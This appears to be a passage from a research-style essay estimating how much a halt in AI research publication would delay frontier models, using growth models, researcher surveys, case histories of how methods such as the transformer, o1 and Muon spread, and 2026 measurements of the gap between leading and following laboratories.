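Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, they forecast that AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top of the lines is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks would be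 delayed by seven years instead of two.

The calendar dates already look too late. METR has since measured a much faster rise in time horizons, but compute spending has not accelerated to match. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI in November 2026. This mismatch is some evidence against strict proportionality. One possible reason is that AI systems now do part of the research, a factor Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out by making experimental compute the only input.

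That simplification also means their main model omits researchers and the grants that train and employ them. An appendix adds human labour *L* by replacing *E* with *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α, where α is about 0.67 at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, freezing the number of researchers while compute keeps growing would cut time-horizon growth by a little over a tenth.

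### A permanent cut causes a limited delay

The appendix's equation also covers a lasting cut in the level of research. In the long run, *A* is proportional to research input raised to the power λ/β, so permanently halving the number of researchers leaves methods about 1.55 times less efficient than they would have been, but still improving at the old rate.

If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.55-fold loss takes about two months to make up. If researchers and experimental compute both fall by half, the delay is about three months.

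Halting public funding would remove a smaller share of research input. If public money pays for a fifth of all research input, the lasting delay at the frontier is one month. This calculation assumes that a dollar spent at a university contributes as much as a dollar spent at OpenAI, and the origins of widely used methods give some reason to doubt that. If universities produce unusually many ideas for their budget, a fifth is too low.

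These delays are short because the inputs grow fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that research input at frontier companies grows roughly threefold a year and that the return to it (the same ratio, λ/β) is about 1. At that pace, losing half the input sets research back by less than eight months, and the effect on capability is smaller because training compute keeps growing. If research input grew by only 25% a year, the same cut would set research back by three years.

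### Where publication would enter

Neither version of the model has a term for publication. A simple way to add one is to let each laboratory benefit from part of the research done elsewhere:

research that counts = own research + *s* × research elsewhere

The number *s* measures the spillover. It is 1 if a laboratory learns everything that others discover and 0 if it learns nothing. A publication halt would lower *s* but probably not to 0, since people change jobs, talk to one another and study rival products.

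Suppose the whole field does five units of research and a halt lowers *s* from 0.5 to 0.2. The table gives the long-run delay, assuming λ/β is 0.95 and growth rates are the same as before.

| Laboratory | Own research | Research that counts, before and after | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader with most of the field's research | 3 | 4.0 → 3.4 | 3 weeks |
| One of five equal laboratories | 1 | 3.0 → 1.8 | 2.3 months |
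| Small follower | 0.2 | 2.6 → 1.16 | 3.7 months |

Even if five equal laboratories went from sharing everything to sharing nothing, each would fall behind by only about seven months. However, the values of *s* are invented, and the calculation assumes that ideas are interchangeable, when a laboratory that had never heard of the transformer could not make up for it with more small refinements.

Publication may also affect λ, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the stepping-on-toes parameter. When this exponent is below 1, people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the research less than doubles the rate of progress. Without papers, they would presumably duplicate more, which would lower λ. A lower λ reduces the growth rate of methods, not just their level, so the delay would lengthen for as long as the halt lasted.

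### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzed these effects without equations in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). In the short run, publishing existing work lets more people use it. He expected this benefit to be small because so much was already public.

In the longer term, openness also changes companies' incentives to do research. A company that has to give its ideas away earns less from them, so a general rule in favour of openness might reduce research spending. Companies would still have some reasons to do original research, because it helps them understand other people's work and gives them a head start while others copy theirs. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open company finds it easier to hire them. Openness also saves laboratories from having to rediscover each other's results. Bostrom concluded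 that a general rule could speed up progress or slow it down, but that a single developer who chose to be more open would probably speed it up.

Under a publication halt, laboratories would waste more effort repeating each other's work, but each could profit from a discovery for longer and might invest more in finding the next one. Secrecy would also no longer put a laboratory at a disadvantage in hiring, because no rival could attract researchers by letting them publish. The halt could therefore either help or hinder private research.

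Bostrom didn't expect small increases in openness to have "more than a modest influence on the speed of AI development" in the long run. The effect on competition seemed more important. If everyone has the same algorithms, laboratories differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them stay close to the leader. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to build once the rest of a system works. In a close race, a developer who stops to build it may lose the lead to someone less careful. Closed development favours large groups, since each group must make every discovery itself.

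The table of invented spillovers fits this view, since it shows a delay of weeks for the leader and months for a follower. But Bostrom was writing about marginal changes in a field where Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work. Ending publication is a much larger change, although the leading American companies have since chosen to publish less.

### A two-year halt in numbers

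A temporary halt is easier to calculate. Keep compute growing 4.1-fold a year and methods improving threefold, and suppose that a two-year halt removes a share *f* of the improvement in methods. Developers come out of it with methods 3^(2*f*) times less efficient than they would have been. At the usual 12.3-fold growth in effective compute, the delay is:

2 × *f* × ln 3 / ln 12.3 = 0.875 × *f* years

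A two-year halt would delay frontier models by less than three months if it removed a quarter of the improvement, and by ten and a half months if it removed all of it. The delay would reach the full two years only if compute also stopped growing.

The answer depends on both growth rates, and the rate for methods is especially uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it from their own data at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. The table shows the delay from a two-year halt under other assumptions.

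| Yearly growth | A quarter of progress in methods lost | All of it lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute 4.1×, methods 3× | 2.6 months | 10.5 months |
| Compute 4.1×, methods 1.5× | 1.3 months | 5.4 months |
| Compute 4.1×, methods 10× | 3.7 months | 14.9 months |
| Compute 4.1×, methods 60× | 4.5 months | 17.8 months |
| Compute 2×, methods 3× | 3.7 months | 14.7 months |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* attributes the rate of 1.5 for small training runs to Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI considers a rate of ten or more possible. The rate of 60 is MIRI's estimate for followers catching up with existing models, so it overstates what the leader would lose. If growth in compute slows in the coming years, as OpenAI projected, the same research halt causes a longer delay (last row), because compute takes longer to make up the loss.

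### Losing a transformer

If a halt instead prevented one discovery as valuable as the transformer, which brought a 352-fold gain over the LSTM, developers would need 2.3 years to make up for the loss at the combined growth rate. If methods stopped improving and only compute grew, they would need 4.2 years.

Adding these years to the delays in the table would count the transformer's effect twice, because the threefold rate is an average over a period that includes the transformer. Dividing the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated by 352 leaves a gain of about 62 times for everything else. That is about 1.5-fold a year over the period Gundlach and colleagues give for the gain, 2012 to 2023, or 1.6-fold if it began in 2014. A two-year halt that removed only this ordinary progress would cause a delay of between three and a half and six months, depending on the period and on whether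 the transformer's advantage kept growing with scale.

Losing the idea would delay progress until growth replaced the gain, after 2.3 years, or until someone else found the idea, whichever came first. For the transformer, rediscovery would probably have come first, because a wait of one or two years looks more likely than a longer one.

### Catching up afterwards

The calculation so far assumes that lost research is never recovered. Jones's equation gives a more optimistic result for developers. With β equal to 1, each year's improvement depends only on how much research people do that year, and because research grows rapidly, the latest year contributes far more than earlier ones. Suppose the quality of methods would have risen from 1 to 81 in four years, and a complete halt covers the first two years.

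| Years since the halt began | Methods without the halt | Methods with the halt | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 months |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 10.5 months |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 1.7 months |
| 4 | 81 | 73 | 2 weeks |

In the third year, developers add 18 with or without the halt. They are missing only the 2 and the 6 from the first two years, and that shortfall soon hardly matters. With β at 0.5, they catch up more slowly and are still almost five months behind a year after the halt ends.

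The table probably overstates how quickly research would recover. Its figures depend on research restarting at the level it would have reached anyway, with the staff still in place and experimental compute still growing during the halt. They also depend on a large amount of research making up for lost time, but some work has to happen in sequence because people need the results of one large training run before they can design the next. Still, it is hard to dispute that research would partly catch up, because researchers returning to neglected problems with several times the compute would make the easiest discoveries first. The ten and a half months from the simple formula are therefore better read as an upper estimate for capabilities that arrive well after the halt.

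### Whether compute can replace researchers

The effect of cutting people or chips depends on whether companies can make up for less of one with more of the other. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies that minimise costs use about σ% more compute per employee. People and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, a shortage of either holds back research however much there is of the other.

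Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips, but σ also matters for a halt. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of salaries to chip rental prices and got σ = 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to people, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute can do researchers' work.

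Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could pay for. Realistic experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, so a company with ten times the chips may not be able to run any more of them. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make people and experiments perfect complements. The price of a frontier experiment had risen faster than salaries, but companies kept paying for experiments.

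The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, the second version is affected most, because it relies on a count of experiments that the assumption holds constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls their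 findings inconclusive.

The review that Josephson took part in found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which supports the second version. Barnett's count of methods that would have been possible with small budgets is evidence against it.

The dispute makes only a modest difference to the estimated delay from a cut in researchers. Suppose people and compute start out equally important and half the people leave. If σ is 2.58, research effort falls by 27%, which at the growth rates used above means a lasting delay of about one and a half months. If people and compute are perfect complements, research effort falls by 50% and the lasting delay is about three months.

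The effect of a compute cap that covers experiments depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute. If σ is 2.58, a company that can't get more experimental compute can still raise its research effort by 47% by doubling its staff. If researchers and experiments are perfect complements, the new staff add nothing to research effort.

### What researchers said in 2022 and 2023

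Surveys of AI researchers offer a check on these models. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 replies from researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Some respondents estimated how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the past decade if there had been less of one input.

| Change over the past decade | Median loss of progress |
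| --- | --- |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding, in universities and companies | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

If progress is steady, a quarter of a decade's progress takes two and a half years, and 35% takes three and a half. The growth model gives two or three months for similar cuts. Part of the gap may arise because research input probably grew more slowly across the whole field in the 2010s than it has at frontier companies since, and a cut does more damage when growth is slower. The respondents also had to decide for themselves what a percentage of progress meant. For a halt that begins now, an estimate in months seems more accurate, though the model can't represent a rare large idea.

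The answers are still useful evidence about diminishing returns. Most respondents thought half the researchers would have produced well over half the progress. They also expected halving funding to reduce progress more than halving effort, perhaps because funding pays for compute as well as people.

The table's questions cover changes of different sizes, so hardware's place at the top doesn't show that it matters most. Hardware that ends the decade four times as expensive is a bigger loss than a budget cut in half. The percentages also aren't shares of a whole, since the last three alone add up to 160%.

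AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that slower falls in hardware costs again had the largest expected effect. Researcher effort and progress in algorithms had the smallest expected effects, though algorithms had ranked well above effort a year earlier. Views on every input varied widely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%.

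Researchers gave talent a much larger role when describing their own projects. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Of those surveyed, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, respondents had dropped projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute.

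The order was different when respondents assessed the field rather than their own work. Compute was the factor they most often strongly agreed had driven AI progress in the past decade, at 59%, compared with 31% for better algorithms. For the next decade they expected the reverse, with 53% for algorithms and 40% for compute.

Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities, so their answers describe ordinary AI research better than frontier work. The heaviest users of compute were more worried about getting enough of it. The results suggest that if public funding stopped, losing people would affect universities sooner than losing machines, but they give little idea of what limits a company like OpenAI.

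All three surveys are now dated, and two predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI, and nearly 23 times as much in a single quarter of 2026. Researchers' expectations were also changing quickly. In the 14 months between the two AI Impacts surveys, forecasts for 21 of 32 specific tasks moved earlier, according to Grace and colleagues. The year by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

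Later surveys have mainly covered acceleration. METR (2025) questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert saw a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster saw an 8% chance. If it did triple, developers would make up for the loss of a given method in a third of the time.

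The old question about researcher effort has also become harder to interpret, because some of that effort now comes from AI systems running on the same chips as the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking managers at frontier companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. Their answers would be better evidence of the effect of a halt than those of thousands of conference authors, but the companies haven't published any.

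## How fast ideas spread between laboratories with and without papers

How much a publication halt would set back a laboratory depends on how much it learns from other people's papers, and the growth model's values for that had to be invented. Past cases give some real evidence, because rivals have tried to match new models with very different amounts of information. Some had the full recipe, some had a hint, and some knew only that it could be done.

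### From the transformer to the copies of GPT-3

Google published the transformer in June 2017, fully describing its design and training, and released the code. Twelve months later, OpenAI released GPT-1, which used the half of Google's network that writes text and was pretrained on several thousand unpublished books. Pretraining had already worked with LSTMs, so nearly every part of GPT-1 came from outside OpenAI. Google answered with its own pretrained transformer, BERT, in October 2018, four months after GPT-1.

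In February 2019, OpenAI described the method behind GPT-2 but at first withheld the largest model and the training text. By August, two graduate students at Brown University had trained a replica of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

GPT-3 took much longer to copy. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, traces how it spread. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but didn't announce it for another year. The first successful deliberate copy, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

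Meta could read the GPT-3 paper throughout those 23 months, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the delay. Rethink Priorities blames the cost of compute first and the shortage of experienced engineers second. GPT-3 cost OpenAI an estimated $49 million in compute, including experiments and failed attempts, while OPT-175B cost Meta about $6 million. Newer chips account for much of the saving, and by 2022 there were also better public tools for training large models. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, could read the same paper but never produced a full-size copy of GPT-3.

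Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to the same study, they were slower because they didn't realise how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. The study ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do first among the factors that sped up the spread of similar models, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. A publication halt that allowed companies to sell their models would leave most of that publicity in place.

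Rethink Priorities also guesses that, without the papers, another developer would have built a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it after about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. A developer that had discovered only the scaling laws would still have had to build the model. If that took as long as Gopher did, the first rival would have arrived after about 13 months instead of seven.

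### GPT-4, AlphaFold 2 and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without explaining how it had built the model. Google announced a model of similar strength, Gemini Ultra, nine months later, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came after a year. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 on Epoch AI's general index appeared in May 2024, after 14 months. Each lag is seven months longer if counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

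At the end of 2020, DeepMind presented the results of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and outlined the method, which gave outsiders a hint. By the time DeepMind published the details the following July, a small academic team had come close to reproducing the system, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Ideas spread fastest in the case of o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think at length before answering, and that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more thinking time. It did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November and released R1, with a paper, in January 2025. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about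 a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1.

| Original | What outsiders had | Follower | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, June 2017 | Full recipe and code | GPT-1, which built on it | 12 months |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Method, but not the text or the largest model | Brown University copy | 6 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Most of the recipe | Gopher | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Most of the recipe | OPT-175B | 23 months |
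| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | An outline | Academic near-copy | 7 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | That it could be done | Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus | 9 to 12 months |
| o1, September 2024 | A hint | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |

DeepSeek matched the secret o1 sooner than anyone matched the published GPT-3 because the cases differ in ways other than secrecy, so this table doesn't show that secrecy helps followers. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, V3, and later reported spending only about $294,000 on the compute that turned it into R1. By contrast, matching GPT-4 required a training run on the scale of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as large as GPT-3's. Skilled people were also scarcer in 2020, when few had trained a model with billions of parameters. And before ChatGPT there was little money in language models, so most companies had no urgent reason to copy one.

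R1 allows a more informative, if rough, comparison because the method stays the same while what people knew about it changes. Between September 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek worked out the method from OpenAI's hint, and Google and Alibaba also released reasoning models. Within days of DeepSeek publishing its recipe, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. The paper came too late to affect the first followers, but it made the method available to people who could never have afforded to search for it.

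### The gap in 2026

The gap between leaders and followers today is a test of how well followers keep up when the leaders publish little. Groups that measured it in 2026 include Epoch AI, CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US government, its British counterpart AISI, and a pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
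| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking, June 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and US models, general ability, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
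| Kimi K3 and US models, general ability, July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The two kinds of gap are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't.

For all of these figures, the testers take the score of the best model in the group that is behind and look up when the leaders were last at that level. For example, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on these scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But both scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, which is a stricter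 rule, the average lag rises from four months to six.

CAISI puts models on a common scale with a method from school testing. Each model has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of a correct answer is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ*−*δ*))

On CAISI's scale, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report imply a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public.

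The estimated gap depends just as much on the choice of index. On a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives over half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 finds Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of hacking ability, reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. Some reports give the gap as a difference in scores, which can't be converted into months. One example is Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

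The true lags are probably longer than the measured ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. For example, Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. The measured lags also show how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level, while the delay that matters in a halt is closer to how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. scaling01 projects that Moonshot AI will need about eight and a half months to match Mythos Preview, which is longer than the backward-looking gap.

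The general figure of four months is also becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for autumn 2026, but only in particular skills. These are the hacking lag already mentioned and a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In November Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its index, so later figures may not be comparable. That month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

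Still, a lag of four to eight months is surprisingly short given the difference in resources. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. If effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, a company with the same methods and a tenth of the compute should be 11 months behind. So the followers must be making up some of the difference. The leading American companies have revealed little about their best models since 2023, so the followers aren't doing this by reading the leaders' papers. But the Chinese developers do read one another's papers, and those of universities and independent researchers.

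### Muon, from a contest to a trillion parameters

Muon is an example of how a published idea spreads through this open part of the field. It began in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Training stops when the model's loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Anyone may submit a faster version, and the full code of every record is public. According to METR's April 2026 analysis, 36 people set 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

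Keller Jordan introduced Muon in the third record, in October 2024. Unlike Adam, Muon works on the changes to a whole matrix of parameters at once. These changes usually have a few strong directions and many weak ones, so an ordinary training step mostly pushes the model along the strong ones. Muon gives all directions roughly equal strength. An exact calculation would be slow, so it repeats a cheap operation that chips do well. In its simplest form, the operation replaces the matrix *X* with:

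1.5*X* − 0.5*XXᵀX*

Each pass changes a direction's strength from *s* to 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Muon uses a tuned version of this formula that strengthens very weak directions faster.

In February 2025 Moonshot AI reported that Muon worked in much bigger models once they added a rule to stop parameters growing too large and adjusted the step size for matrices of different shapes. In its tests, Muon needed about half the compute of AdamW. In July 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon and another fix to keep attention scores from exploding. Z.ai released GLM-4.5, also trained with Muon, the same month. In nine months, Muon had gone from the small models of a hobby contest to one 8,000 times larger.

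Under a publication halt, Jordan could still have invented Muon, perhaps as an employee of OpenAI. Moonshot AI would then have had to discover it independently or do without it. Missing a twofold gain would set a developer back a little over three months if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and less if the gain applies only to pretraining.

The contestants also relied largely on other people's papers. METR classified each record by where its idea came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, 86% of the speedup came from outside the contest. This probably overstates how much the contestants needed the literature. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, when there were still plenty of known methods to import, but a third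 of the later records were inventions. People who couldn't import ideas might have started inventing sooner. The classification also depends on one analyst's judgement, with help from an AI model, and the records leave out failed attempts.

### Channels that a publication halt leaves open

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, including the results of failed experiments, which papers rarely mention. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and they didn't need the paper to build something similar. But job changes don't favour followers over leaders. Epoch AI points to moves from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI, and to many more from universities to the big companies. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so one would expect more knowledge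 to flow towards the leaders than away from them.

Followers gain more from training on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. The follower sends many prompts to the stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. It doesn't need to know how the stronger model works. DeepSeek tested this by training smaller models on answers from its R1 model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 itself scored 79.8%. After distillation, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, according to Epoch AI.

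Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. Distilled models often have less knowledge outside the tested subjects, and broad reasoning ability seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning as well. A follower also can't distil a model that its owner keeps private, so distillation can bring a follower close to the frontier but does little to advance it.

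Stopping distillation takes separate measures. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an American security think tank, treats distillation as a Chinese campaign to get around American limits on chip exports. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. The Fudan commentary reports that by May 2026 the White House had issued a memorandum against it, both houses of Congress were working on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to coordinate their defences. If these measures work while the leaders publish nothing, followers will lose their best substitute for papers. Ahmed lists the crackdown, export controls and the immaturity of China's own chips among the reasons Chinese developers may fall further behind.

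In 2022, Rethink Priorities found no sign that leaks had helped GPT-3-like models spread. But in March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA models leaked online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. GPT-4's reported size of 1.8 trillion parameters also comes from leaks, and OpenAI has never confirmed it. A leaked method would help a follower more than leaked weights, which provide one finished model. Outsiders would rarely hear of a leaked method, though, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that methods don't leak.

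A released product also reveals a lot about how it was made. Users can roughly estimate a model's size from its speed and its price relative to other models. They can also guess what its developers trained it on from the kinds of task it has suddenly become good at. Most importantly, they learn that what it does is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because a laboratory will put far more effort into a method once somebody has shown that it works. As o1 showed, a product and a short announcement can be enough for a well-funded rival to build something similar.

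None of these channels gets rid of the lag. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, during which the leaders would keep working. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy what works elsewhere.

### Who gains from publication

Publication now seems to help followers most. The leaders have more researchers, far more compute for experiments and their own unpublished results, so they are less likely to learn something new from any one outside paper. A small developer that lost access to papers would have to repeat work it can barely afford. Since Chinese and open-weight developers publish more than their American rivals, a halt would mainly deprive them of each other's work. They might fall several months further behind, judging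 by the six-month guess for GPT-3 and the roughly three months that Moonshot AI gained from Muon.

Leading laboratories also gain from publication. Epoch AI stresses that they can copy followers just as followers copy them, and more easily when the follower publishes everything. OpenAI can use DeepSeek's GRPO and its compact form of attention for free. In March 2022, OpenAI could also read DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which corrected the scaling rule OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that the correction cut the cost of a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. Without the paper, OpenAI might have kept wasting compute until it noticed the mistake itself.

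The history of the transformer suggests a larger effect on the frontier. Google had the design first, but OpenAI scaled it up into GPT-3. If Google had kept the transformer secret, OpenAI would have had to wait for someone else to find it, and Google might have gone on using it for translation and search without seeing what a much bigger model could do. Publication sped up progress at the frontier by bringing the design to a company willing to scale it up. This effect matters less now that every large developer is scaling up and testing new designs, but it could matter again if the next big idea comes from a company or university that doesn't see its value.

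A halt also can't withdraw ideas that are already published, and some of those have yet to prove useful. Google published multi-query attention, which saves memory, in 2019. Researchers had tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and Josephson notes that its benefits became apparent only as models grew. Google's PaLM used it in 2022. Developers who lost access to new papers could still retry years of older ideas on larger models.

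## Progress inside laboratories that publish little

OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their methods secret, so outsiders can't count how many came from other people's papers. But in November and December 2026 both companies released figures on how fast their models have improved, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator look at its research. If progress inside these companies sped up while the leading American developers were publishing less, new papers from their rivals can't have been the main cause.

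### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain summarized this record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year along the first line and by 0.156 a year along the second, which is 7.1 times as steep. At those rates, the loss fell by no more than 0.09 between 2022 and the start of 2026, and by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026.

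*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives some of the individual values. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI hadn't released by November. If these are natural logarithms per token, as in the "chocolate" example, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 40% to 47% and then 48%. At the old rate, even the small last step would have taken more than a year.

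Scaling laws make a speed-up like this surprising. In a formula of the kind Ho and colleagues used, steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller falls in loss. To get larger falls, a developer needs much faster growth in compute, better methods, or better data. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each contributed, and they can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing the lowest loss any model could reach on OpenAI's code. Suppose each doubling of compute removes 6.2% of the loss above that minimum, as in Gundlach and colleagues' small transformers. The improvement from GPT-4o to Astra is then equivalent to about 6 times the compute if the minimum is zero, and nearly 1,000 times if it is 0.6.

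The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. That change came almost two years before the bend, so it could distort the flat part of the record but is unlikely to explain the steep part.

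Broad measures of capability don't show the same acceleration. According to 机器之心, METR put the acceleration in loss at between 4 and 10 times but found no comparable jump in Epoch AI's capability index. In December, METR researchers suggested that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note. Pretraining loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on how well a model uses its own long reasoning. The sevenfold figure doesn't show that capability is growing seven times faster.

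### A breakthrough or a backlog

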